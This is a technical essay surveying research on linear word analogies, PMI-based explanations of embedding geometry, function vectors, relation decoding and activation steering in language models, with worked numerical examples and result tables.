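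Multiplying by a matrix can map two different vectors to the same output, because it may discard the ways in which they differ. It can also reverse an activation h's component along a unit vector u, which gives h − 2(h·u)u. This can swap "hot" and "cold" if they differ only in the sign of that component, which adding a fixed vector cannot do.

Even matrices have limits. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, call a relation linear if there are two matrices L and R for which La + Rb = 0 whenever a and b are related, and only then. Take the relation between countries and their official languages:

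L(Switzerland) + R(French) = 0

L(Switzerland) + R(German) = 0

L(France) + R(French) = 0

Adding the last two equations and subtracting the first gives L(France) + R(German) = 0, so German would be an official language of France. Nayyeri and colleagues list this problem among the known limits of several TransE extensions.

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues measured how closely such matrices could fit the relations in the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which they extended to at least 100 word pairs per relation. They used GloVe vectors and two transformer models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. The error is scaled so that a perfect fit scores 0 and every unrelated pair must score at least 1. It was between 1.11 and 1.30 for parts and wholes, where most words have several partners, but about 0.33 with all three sets of vectors for opposites with no middle ground.

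The error was 0 for inflection and derivation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two GloVe vectors together have 600 numbers and each relation had only about 100 to 200 pairs, so matrices could probably fit a random one-to-one pairing of the same words. The result also doesn't show that a fixed difference would work, and the parallelogram rule got only about 10% of the derivation questions right.

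Adding a vector inside a language model can have effects that the proofs don't cover. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a single vector that, when added to the activations, makes a model produce antonyms in both directions. This is possible because the later layers compute some function g of the sum, and g(hot + v) can be "cold" while g(cold + v) is "hot". The vector triggers a computation in those layers instead of representing the difference between two words. Consistent with this, adding it at late layers, where little computation remains, had almost no effect. The proofs therefore limit only those steering vectors that must give the answer by addition alone.

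### When one pair of words has several relations

Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, tested another consequence of treating relations as differences. If the relation between two words is a vector, then the similarity of two relations is the similarity of two vectors, which must obey the same geometric constraints as any distance.

People rated, from 1 to 7, how similar the relations in two word pairs were. Cosines between the pairs' vector differences in word2vec or GloVe predicted these ratings best for people and their tools, such as "farmer" and "tractor". The cosines failed completely for synonyms and opposites, because these relations are symmetric and the algebra leaves no usable direction for them. They also failed for pairs such as "fire" and "cold", where the second word names a quality that the first lacks.

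The second experiment tested whether the order of the two pairs matters. It shouldn't if people judge relations by the cosine between two differences, which is the same in either order. Chen and colleagues chose 500 comparisons and collected about 50 ratings of each in both orders, with no participant seeing the same comparison twice. The average rating was 4.76 when "angry : smile" came before "exhausted : run", and 2.36 in the opposite order. The researchers suggest that the first pair brings to mind a relation that people then look for in the second. Anger makes people unwilling to smile, much as exhaustion makes them unwilling to run. But someone who sees "exhausted : run" first may think of running as the cause of exhaustion, a relation that doesn't fit the other pair because smiling doesn't cause anger.

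Order made a statistically significant difference in only 77 of the 500 comparisons, but that is more than the roughly 25 expected by chance, so the asymmetry is real.

The third experiment tested the triangle inequality, the rule that if x is close to y and y is close to z, then x can't be very far from z. The researchers wrote 12 sets of three word pairs that they expected to violate it, and 60 people rated how good the analogies between the pairs were. One set was "nurse : patient", "mother : baby" and "frog : tadpole". A nurse cares for a patient as a mother cares for a baby, and a baby grows into an adult as a tadpole grows into a frog, but nurses and patients have little in common with frogs and tadpoles. Across the 12 sets, the two analogies with the middle pair averaged 5.44 and 5.43, while the analogy between the outer pairs averaged 2.99.

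Low ratings for the outer pairs aren't enough to prove a violation, since two short distances can add up to a moderately long one. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020), in *Parallelograms revisited*, therefore worked out how low the third rating could go. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and assumed that similarity falls exponentially with distance, s = exp(−d). The triangle inequality then becomes

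s(x, z) ≥ s(x, y) × s(y, z)

For the set with the nurse, the two high ratings rescale to 0.76 and 0.89, so the third should be at least 0.68, but it was 0.24. Nine of the 12 sets reliably violated the inequality. The exact threshold depends on the assumed link between similarity and distance. The researchers designed the sets to produce violations, so the result shows that violations exist but not how common they are.

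Chen and colleagues conclude that better word vectors can't overcome these violations. That holds if each word has one fixed vector, because the difference between "mother" and "baby" is then also fixed and can't represent care in one comparison and growth in another. But a language model's activation for "mother" depends on the surrounding text, so the difference may change with the context. Peterson and colleagues accept that a parallelogram rule using context-specific vectors remains possible.

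### What people answer and what they think is good

Peterson and colleagues also tested the parallelogram rule on open-ended analogies, in which people supplied the fourth word themselves. They gathered about 30 answers to each question. On average, roughly half the participants gave the most common answer, and the rest were split among many other answers.

The researchers then ranked every word in the vocabulary by closeness to B − A + C and, separately, by closeness to C alone. Where the two rankings of a human answer differed, closeness to C ranked it higher in 57% of cases with GloVe and 54% with word2vec, making it a modestly better predictor of the full range of answers. For the most common answer to each question, the parallelogram rule did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that people who feel rushed or confused may fall back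 on a similar word that comes easily to mind.

Liu and colleagues followed up this possibility by separating the answers people give from the answers they think are good. They had six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, answer 846 of the same questions 40 times each. They then recruited 390 people to rate completed analogies from the largest of the three question sets, and excluded the 13% who failed attention checks. The raters judged how similar the relation between C and D was to the relation between A and B, without knowing the source of the answer.

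Five of the six models received higher average ratings than people did, but by less than 0.2 points on a 1-to-7 scale. This lead largely disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, so it came mostly from weaker answers given by a minority of people. The lead was larger on questions where the models' answers fitted the parallelogram in GloVe better than the human answers did, and slightly smaller where the models' answers were more similar to C.

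Similarity to C still predicted the full range of answers better, for both models and people. Liu and colleagues reply that average ranks exaggerate this advantage, because 1% of the human answers account for half of the parallelogram rule's average rank. That is a fair objection to averages, but it doesn't explain the 57% in the earlier study. That figure is based on how often each ranking did better, so extreme cases get no extra weight.

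Liu and colleagues tested whether the models themselves use parallelograms. They took word vectors from the residual streams of four open-weight models, at every fourth layer, and compared the cosine between B − A and D − C with the human ratings. The table gives the standardised effect, which is the number of standard deviations the rating rises when the cosine rises by one standard deviation.

| Source of the word vectors | Effect on ratings |
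|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.193 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.094 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.041 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.033 |

The figures for the language models come from words presented alone. The predictions were even weaker when the vectors came from words within the analogy, which is some evidence that context would not make the rule work. Even for GloVe, the correlation of 0.19 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings.

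A rule can describe good answers even when a system doesn't use that rule to find them. Someone may answer "queen" because "king and queen" is a familiar phrase, and the answer will still complete the parallelogram in GloVe. The models may still sometimes add differences despite the weak results for their own vectors, since the relation could be present at another token or take a form that this cosine misses. But a model's success at analogies is no evidence that adding a difference between two of its activations can steer it.

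## Why do concept differences line up at all?

Word2vec and GloVe learn only from which words appear near which others. Neither is trained to form parallelograms, so the regularity of the differences between their word vectors must come from regularities in text.

### Counting neighbours

Suppose a small corpus contains 1,600 pairs of neighbouring words, and this table counts how often each word on the left appears near each word at the top.

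| | boy | girl | prince | princess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 240 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| woman | 80 | 240 | 20 | 60 |
| king | 60 | 20 | 240 | 80 |
| queen | 20 | 60 | 80 | 240 |

Every row and column adds up to 400, so if words combined at random, each cell would hold 400 × 400 / 1,600 = 100. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the actual frequency of a pair with this chance level:

PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

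With natural logarithms, it is log(240/100) = 0.88 for "king" and "prince", and log(20/100) = −1.61 for "king" and "girl". If each word's vector is its row of PMI values, then

woman − man = (−1.10, 1.10, −1.10, 1.10)

queen − king = (−1.10, 1.10, −1.10, 1.10)

and the parallelogram rule holds exactly. It fails for the raw counts, where the differences are (−160, 160, −40, 40) and (−40, 40, −160, 160), with a cosine of only 0.47.

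A real table for 100,000 words would have ten billion cells. Word2vec compresses the same information into a few hundred numbers per word. It gives each word two vectors, w for when it is the central word and c for when it is a neighbour. For each pair that occurs in the text, training raises that pair's w·c and lowers w·c for k randomly drawn pairs. Levy and Goldberg proved in 2014 that, with enough dimensions, the best solution is w·c = PMI − log k. GloVe fits w·c to the logarithm of the pair's count minus a correction for each word, which has much the same form. Both methods therefore approximately factorise the PMI table, meaning that multiplying the two sets of vectors roughly reproduces it.

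The approximation is loose. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, calculated what the vectors of 10,000 common words would be if they were a linear function of the PMI table. The calculated vectors had an average correlation of 0.64 with the vectors that word2vec learned from the same text.

If the fit were exact, every context vector c would satisfy

c·(b − a) = PMI(b, c) − PMI(a, c) = log [p(c | b) / p(c | a)]

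The difference between the vectors for words a and b thus encodes how much more often each context word appears near b than near a. In the table, "girl" is three times as common near "woman" as near "man", and three times as common near "queen" as near "king". Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst prove in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) that for an exact word2vec factorisation, two differences are equal if and only if these ratios match for every word in the vocabulary.

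### What must be equal across pairs

Ethayarajh and his colleagues also looked for a condition that depends mainly on how often the words in the analogy occur with each other. It uses a quantity that they call co-occurrence shifted PMI:

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

According to their theorem, "A is to B as C is to D" forms an exact parallelogram when

csPMI(A, B) = csPMI(C, D) and csPMI(A, C) = csPMI(B, D)

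and the four words' rows in the PMI table lie in one plane. The theorem assumes an exact factorisation, the same probability ρ for every word of appearing near itself, and word and context vectors that are equal up to a scale factor λ. One can then replace the dot products in |x − y|² = x·x + y·y − 2x·y with PMI values, which gives

λ|x − y|² = 2 log ρ − csPMI(x, y)

Pairs with equal csPMI are therefore equally far apart, and the two equations require opposite sides of the figure to have the same length.

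*Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) objects that equal opposite sides don't guarantee a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. Requiring the four points to lie in a plane rules out most of these cases, but not all. The pairs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1), (4, 0) lie in a plane and have opposite sides of equal length, yet their differences, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles. The csPMI conditions are therefore necessary but not quite sufficient for a parallelogram, while the condition on ratios is sufficient.

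Ethayarajh and colleagues compared csPMI with accuracy on 14 relations from the Google test set, using vectors trained on Wikipedia. The more csPMI varied among a relation's word pairs, the less often the parallelogram rule worked, with a correlation of −0.70. Four of the relations show both the trend and its exceptions:

| Relation | Median co-occurrences per pair | Variance of csPMI | Accuracy |
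|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of well-known countries | 3,436.5 | 0.35 | 95.4% |
| Family (male and female words) | 1,855 | 2.90 | 83.6% |
| Past tense | 444 | 1.02 | 65.1% |
| Currencies | 19 | 4.01 | 9.2% |

Past tenses have lower variance than family words but also lower accuracy. Frequency may explain part of the overall correlation, because rare pairs have noisier counts and less accurate vectors. Across random word pairs, the correlation between −csPMI and squared distance was 0.50, so each measure accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

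The theorem also helps explain why some sensible analogies fail. "Open is to closed as high is to low" is unlikely to work, because all four words have several meanings and each word's counts combine them.

### Errors that one can calculate from text

Allen and Hospedales started from the fact that parallelograms are inexact and asked what the gap consists of. They say that two groups of words paraphrase each other if the same words tend to appear around both. For "king" and "queen", the groups are {queen, man} and {king, woman}, and for every context word c,

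PMI(queen, c) = PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) + PMI(woman, c) + paraphrase error + dependence error

The paraphrase error is log [p(c | queen, man) / p(c | king, woman)], which is zero if c is equally likely near either group. The dependence error measures whether the words within each group occur together more or less often than independent words would, both overall and near c. The two groups contribute with opposite signs, so this error cancels if "queen" and "man" depend on each other about as strongly as "king" and "woman" do. The word statistics of the text therefore determine any deviation from the parallelogram in the PMI table. The learned vectors add a further error because they compress the table.

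This formula is an identity, so it holds for any text in which the probabilities are defined. To explain analogies, the paraphrase error must also be small when the rule works, and Fournier and Dunbar tested this on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the word groups needed for the Bigger Analogy Test Set ever occurred within a window of five words. Word2vec, trained with the same window, still solved analogies at the expected rate. Where the error could be calculated, the group that should have been the best paraphrase usually ranked in the millions among roughly 100 million candidates.

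Counts of three-word combinations are very noisy in a corpus of this size, which probably exaggerates the errors. But word2vec learned from the same text using only pairs of words, so the regularity must be present in the pair counts.

### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive this regularity solely from how often pairs of words occur together. In their model, a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as female, royal or plural, and each attribute independently affects which words appear nearby. How often two words occur together, relative to chance, is then a product with one factor per attribute.

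The table of counts follows this pattern with two attributes. The factor for gender is 1.5 if two words match and 0.5 if they don't, and the factor for royalty is 1.6 or 0.4. "King" and "prince" match on both, so they occur together 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4 times as often as chance predicts. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

log(1.5 × 1.6) = log 1.5 + log 1.6 = 0.41 + 0.47 = 0.88

Let g be 1 for female words and −1 for male ones, let r be 1 for royal words and −1 for others, and let g′ and r′ be the same for the context word. One formula then gives every PMI value in the table:

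PMI = −0.37 + 0.55 gg′ + 0.69 rr′

Going from "man" to "woman" changes g from −1 to 1 and so adds 1.10 g′, whatever r is. Going from "king" to "queen" adds exactly the same, which makes gender a fixed direction. Without the logarithm, the ratio to chance is

(1 + 0.5 gg′)(1 + 0.6 rr′) = 1 + 0.5 gg′ + 0.6 rr′ + 0.3 gg′rr′

and the last term makes the effect of gender depend on royalty.

With d attributes there are 2ᵈ possible words, but the PMI table needs at most d + 1 dimensions. For d = 8, nine dimensions are enough to represent all 256 words, and every parallelogram is exact no matter how strong each attribute is.

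Korchinski and colleagues used this to explain how accuracy changes with the number of dimensions. An embedding with K dimensions keeps the K strongest patterns in the table. If the table contains raw ratios, increasing K tends to add single attributes first and products such as gg′rr′ later, so accuracy rises and can then fall. Taking logarithms removes the products, and in simulations with d = 8, accuracy reached 100% at K = 8 and stayed there. On Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words, logarithms also worked better than raw ratios, and accuracy levelled off at high K.

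The parallelograms persist even when the table is noisy or mostly missing. Random noise in every cell has little effect in a large vocabulary, because the strength of the attribute patterns grows with the number of words, while the strength of the noise grows only with the square root of that number. Keeping many more dimensions than there are attributes eventually includes the noise. Another simulation, with d = 12, used only 15% of the possible words, which removes over 97% of the table, and also added noise. Accuracy was still excellent once K reached 12.

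They also deleted the cells that link the two words of each pair in a relation, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". Accuracy fell very little, both in the model and on Wikipedia. The direction comes from how "king" and "queen" relate to thousands of other words, so removing a few cells has little effect on it. This result counts against csPMI as an explanation of approximate parallelograms, because deleting the cell directly changes the csPMI of "king" and "queen" but barely moves their vectors.

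The model's assumption that attributes are independent is less realistic. Random noise doesn't test what happens when two attributes interact systematically, and Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out words with several meanings and attributes arranged in hierarchies.

### The last step of a language model

A language model also ends with a dot product. The logit of a possible next token y is h·w(y), where h is the final activation and w(y) is the token's unembedding vector. In the ratio of two probabilities, the rest of the softmax cancels:

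log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·(w(queen) − w(king))

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why such differences should be parallel. The first resembles the argument about ratios. If the odds of female against male are the same in every text that leaves gender open, then the differences for all male and female pairs are parallel, at least in the part of the space that those texts determine. This condition is strict because the odds differ between, for example, a text about nurses and one about soldiers.

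The second reason is gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its error. When a text makes the gender clear, the word of the wrong gender should have a probability close to zero, which requires a very large difference in logits. Jiang and colleagues prove, for a simplified problem with a single concept, that enlarging this difference through gradient descent turns the unembedding differences for all word pairs towards one direction. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between unembedding differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. In Llama 2, directions taken from texts matched those taken from words less closely than in the simulations, but directions for the same concept were still more similar than those for unrelated concepts.

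### Which concepts should be independent?

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) define when a steering vector for one concept should not change another. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word can't change from English to both French and Russian at once.

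Let d(W) be the direction shared by the unembedding differences for a concept W. A vector v that steers W alone must satisfy

v·d(W) > 0 and v·d(Z) = 0

for every concept Z that is separable from W. When one steers at the last layer, d(W) is proportional to the gradient of the logit difference, so these are the earlier requirements that v·∇s be positive and v·∇t be zero.

The vector that changes W without changing other concepts may differ from d(W). Suppose that d(gender) is (1, 0) and d(capital letter) is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) raises the log odds of both a female word and a capital letter by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the log odds of a female word by 1 and leaves those of a capital letter unchanged.

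The cosine between these two directions is 0.71, but that doesn't make the concepts related. One can multiply all unembedding vectors by any invertible matrix A and all final activations by the inverse of its transpose, and every probability stays the same while the angles change. Park and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary dot product with a causal inner product, under which separable concepts are at right angles. They estimate it as

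⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀΣ⁻¹b

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. The estimate assumes that for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, one concept says nothing about a separable one. The steering vector is then v = Σ⁻¹d(W). If words in the example vary equally and independently in gender and capitalisation, Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the formula gives (1, −1), as required.

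In Llama 2 7B, a gender vector made this way turned "queen" into the most likely continuation of "Long live the", without changing the relative odds of "King" and "king". Park and colleagues also found that most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal. This is weaker evidence, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same pattern almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't occur, and Lee and colleagues cite a finding that rescaling by the covariance can make even random vectors nearly orthogonal.

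### More concepts than dimensions

A space with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably represents far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies how networks can represent the extra concepts by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Superposition makes Park and colleagues' conditions impossible to meet in full. If the two-dimensional example also has a plural direction of (0, 1), adding the vector (1, −1) lowers the log odds of a plural by 1. No vector except zero is at right angles to both (1, 1) and (0, 1).

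This kind of overlap is called interference, and it isn't always random. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), interference behaves like noise when concepts are rare and only weakly correlated, but a network can arrange correlated concepts so that they reinforce one another. Steering may disrupt this arrangement, because it strengthens one concept without the others that usually occur with it.

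A second problem arises when one estimates a direction from examples. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that other factors that occur together with the target in the data may contaminate the result. If an activation is a sum of concept directions eⱼ, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present, the average difference is

v = Δ(honesty) e(honesty) + Σⱼ Δⱼ eⱼ

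where Δ is the average gap between the positive and negative examples in how strongly a concept is present. Some of the unwanted gaps arise by chance. Suppose that the gap in honesty is 1 and that 100 other concepts, with directions at right angles, vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 example pairs, each of them leaves an average gap of about 0.1, and together they add an error of length 0.1 × √100 = 1. The cosine between v and the honesty direction is then only about 0.71. With 10,000 pairs it rises to 0.995.

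Collecting more pairs doesn't remove an unintended difference that consistently separates the two sets of examples. If the honest examples are also calmer, for instance, v will contain calmness as well as honesty. Contrastive activation addition avoids many such differences by using pairs that differ only in the answer letter, but any differences that come with the answer itself remain.

### From gender to honesty

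All of these theories assume that a concept has a consistent effect on the probabilities of words, whatever else is being said. In the attribute model, being female multiplies how often "girl" appears nearby by the same factor, whether the person is royal or ordinary. They also assume that the model turns dot products into log probabilities and has enough text and dimensions to learn the pattern.

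Honesty can't multiply the odds of "yes" by a fixed factor, because "yes" is the honest answer to some questions and a lie in reply to others. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that truthfulness doesn't correspond to particular pairs of tokens. Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, but those concepts still concern the kind of word that comes next.

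A model could still represent honesty as a fixed direction in a middle layer, with later layers determining which word is honest. The proofs don't cover this case because they apply only to the final layer. Lee and colleagues note that steering and linear classifiers usually work best in the middle layers, and they list the reason as an open problem. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an abstract concept may take up more than one dimension, in which case no single vector would capture it.

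## Does the arithmetic hold inside large language models?

A language model's activation for a word represents the word's meaning, spelling and capitalisation, along with whatever else helps predict the next token. The meanings of four words could therefore form a parallelogram even if their activations don't, because the activations also contain information other than meaning. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested this idea in Llama 2 7B.

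### Filtering an activation

To get a vector for "Athens", the researchers ran the model on "She travelled to Athens" and recorded the last token's activation at one layer. They gave every word in a task the same opening because a word on its own can be ambiguous. "Real", for example, is hard to recognise as a currency, and accuracy on currencies was much lower without the opening "You will have to pay in". They then computed Athens − Greece + China and checked whether the result was closer to Beijing than to any other word in the task.

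They repeated the test after filtering every activation through a matrix derived from the model's attention heads, the parallel units that copy information between tokens. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads in each layer. A head reduces an activation to 128 numbers with a matrix V and expands them back to 4,096 with a matrix O, so the product OV determines what the head can copy. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, had identified "concept" heads, which copy whole words by their meaning, and "token" heads, which copy the literal tokens. Disabling the token heads made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

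The concept filter is the sum of these products for the 80 strongest concept heads:

L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀

Applying a linear filter L before the arithmetic gives the same result as applying it afterwards, because La − Lb + Lc = L(a − b + c). But the filter can change which word is nearest to that result. Suppose each word is represented by two numbers, the first for meaning and the second for spelling, and Athens − Greece + China comes to (3, 1). If Beijing is at (3, 4) and China is at (2, 1), China is nearer, at a distance of 1 compared with Beijing's 3. With a filter that keeps only the first number, Beijing's distance falls to 0 and China's stays at 1.

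The concept filter raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. On capital cities, the arithmetic did as well as the model did with five solved examples. The researchers chose the heads for how they copy text, so they did not fit the filter to the analogies. Keeping only the filter's 256 strongest directions out of 4,096 did not reduce accuracy.

Which filter works best depends on the task:

| Task | Example | Result |
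|---|---|---|
| Capitals, male and female family words | uncle : aunt | Concept heads work best |
| Present participles, verbs ending in -s | search : searches | Token heads work best |
| Plural nouns | cow : cows | Both kinds work |
| Adverbs, comparatives, superlatives | big : bigger | Neither beats the sum of all heads |
| Opposites | likely : unlikely | All fail |

The failure on opposites follows from the algebra. Feucht and colleagues also expected trouble with relations in which many items share an answer, such as a word and its first letter, and with complex relations, such as a national park and its state. The mediocre results for participles surprised them more. In many of the participle errors, the nearest word was one of the words in the question, a problem Linzen also found with word2vec.

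These scores aren't comparable with those for word2vec and GloVe, because Feucht and colleagues searched only the words in each task, whereas earlier tests searched tens of thousands of words. The currency task, for example, has just 30 countries. But they apparently allowed the words in the question as answers, which makes the test harder. They didn't add any of these differences to a running model. Their result is evidence that activations contain regular differences, and that measuring agreement between raw activations can underestimate how regular those differences are.

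In *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) report an even closer fit to simple algebra. They gave six models prompts with five solved word pairs and kept only the 30 directions in which the activations varied most. Along each direction, they modelled the answer's activation as a weighted sum of the activations of the question word and of the separator before the answer. The three best fits explained 65% to 99% of the variation on average, depending on the model and task, compared with 1 or 2% when they shuffled the answers. Pushing the last token's activation along the best three directions changed the model's answer in at least 70% of trials for 11 of 12 combinations of model and task. An equally large push along the worst three changed it in at most 25% of trials.

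The second experiment shows that those directions affect the output. The first experiment is weaker evidence of arithmetic with meanings. The model predicts the answer from the separator, which comes after the question word, so the separator's activation may already contain the answer.

### Vectors that select a task

Given a few pairs such as "hot : cold", a language model can infer the task and apply it to a new word, which is known as in-context learning. In 2023, researchers found that a single vector could replace the examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* describes how to build one:

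1. Run the model on many prompts with ten solved pairs each, and average the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer reveal the task.
3. Replace one head's output at a time with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Add up the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects. The sum is the function vector.

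For GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, the vector was built from only ten of the model's 448 heads. Adding it about a third of the way up the network raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, with no examples in the prompt. In the much larger Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. Both results count only questions that the model could answer when it had ten examples. With the vector added, GPT-J's accuracy ranged from 19.7% for past tenses to 83.2% for capitals.

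A function vector could work just by making certain words more likely, such as the names of capitals. To test this, the researchers converted each function vector directly into word probabilities, then built a substitute that matched its 100 most likely words. The substitute for opposites reached 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original. The substitute for capitals reached 58.1%, so making certain words more likely explains much more of the effect for some tasks than for others.

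Function vectors sometimes obey a parallelogram rule of their own, with tasks at the corners instead of words. For a prompt that lists several countries, one can compute

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

where "last copy" is the vector for repeating the last item. The sum gave the last country's capital 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector built directly for that task and 32% for ten examples in the prompt. The same recipe reached only 6% for translating the last word into French, which GPT-J did correctly 45% of the time with examples. In seven of eight tasks the sum beat the directly built vector, but it beat ten examples in only three.

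### Relations that a matrix can decode

Also in 2023, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how a model gets from "Miles Davis plays the" to "trumpet". By the middle layers, the activation s for the name already contains many facts about him, and the later layers pick out the one that the sentence calls for. The researchers approximated this step with a matrix and a fixed vector:

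o ≈ βWs + b

Here o is the activation that the model turns into its answer. W lists how much each number in o changes with each number in s, averaged over eight example subjects, and β is a multiplier that corrects for W underestimating these changes. The researchers then measured how often the formula gave the same first token as the full model.

In GPT-J, the matrix matched the model for most subjects in 48% of the 47 relations tested. For companies and their chief executives, it scored at most 6%, although GPT-J could name 69 of these executives. The researchers also tried s + b, which adds a fixed difference as the parallelogram rule does. For every type of relation, this matched the model less often than the matrix did. A relation can therefore be linear in this broader sense without being a fixed difference that one can add.

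They also used the formula in reverse. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they added

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

to the activation for his name, where o′ is the answer activation for a guitarist. For almost all relations, these edits succeeded more often than the formula predicted the model's own answers. Each edit is a kind of steering vector, but it depends on both the old and the new answer, and W⁻¹ first has to convert a difference between answers into a difference between subjects.

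The contrast between relations persists in newer models. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, measured 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers in OLMo 3 7B. One explanation is training data, since *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that the formula works better for facts whose subject and object often appear together in the training text. Rohweder and colleagues found a stronger predictor by estimating, without using the relation, what the model was likely to say about each subject after the neutral words "is known for". Across 28 relations, this predictor had a rank correlation of 0.74 with how well the formula worked, compared with 0.46 for how often the subject and object appeared together. A fact seems easier to decode linearly if the model strongly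 associates it with the subject.

Part of the variation comes from the scoring. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to where they had studied began with the token "University", which a formula can match without identifying the institution. Matching the model is also easier when there are only two possible answers, as with a name's gender. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) used a different method that avoids the averaged derivatives, and still found that linearity varied with the model, the layer and how they phrased the relation.

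### Function vectors in 36 models

The 2023 work on function vectors covered a handful of models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried the method on 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They also tested task vectors, a similar method from 2023 that replaces a whole activation instead of adding to it. The replacement comes from a prompt containing five examples.

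For each combination of model and task, the table compares the accuracy at the best layer with the model's accuracy when it saw five examples. It shows how many combinations reached a given share of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
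| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The search behind the second row covered eight steering strengths, from 0.5 to 64, and eight numbers of heads, from 2 to 1,024. Many of the failures at default settings were therefore due to poor tuning. But taking the best of so many settings overstates how well the method works, and even then about a quarter of the combinations did not reach half of the five-example accuracy.

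The idea that a few heads carry the task also held only in some cases. For capitals in Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and kept improving up to 512. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' sizes, numbers of heads and other design features, but found no pattern that explained which models responded.

The choice of tasks probably lowers these averages. Eight of the 11 tasks are translations, four of them from English into another language, and these worked poorly in many models. Task vectors also worked reasonably well in all seven larger models they were tested on. The results show that success in two or three models is a poor predictor of success in others, but they don't refute the original findings for GPT-J or Llama 2.

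### Three versions of the linear representation hypothesis

All of these experiments bear on the linear representation hypothesis, but they test different claims:

- One can read a concept from activations with a linear formula.
- One can change how a concept affects the output by adding a vector.
- Every concept that the network uses is a direction.

The third claim is false, since some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but steering doesn't need it. In their survey, Lee and colleagues object that no experiment could refute the weaker claim that some concepts are directions, because anyone can reply that a concept that failed the test wasn't one of the "some". They propose limiting each claim to one model, one layer, one concept and one dataset, and specifying whether it is about reading the concept or about how the model uses it.

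Each of these details can change the result. The survey describes a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when the concept was redefined as the current player's pieces versus the opponent's. In GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues could decode which sport a person plays from layers 7 to 17, after which accuracy collapsed. When they removed the words "plays the sport of" from the prompt, so that the answer came straight after the name, accuracy kept improving in the later layers.

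Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that reading and changing even involve different mathematical objects. A probe is a linear classifier that reads a concept by computing w·h. If one multiplies every activation by an invertible matrix A, a steering vector v and a probe w must change in different ways to keep their meaning, like the activations and unembedding vectors at the final layer:

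v′ = Av and w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw

Doubling the first of two coordinates turns a steering vector of (1, 1) into (2, 1), but it turns a probe of (1, 1) into (0.5, 1), so their earlier match depended on the choice of units. A rotation changes both vectors in the same way, so they still match. Comparing a probe with a steering vector by cosine therefore assumes that the ordinary lengths and angles are the right ones.

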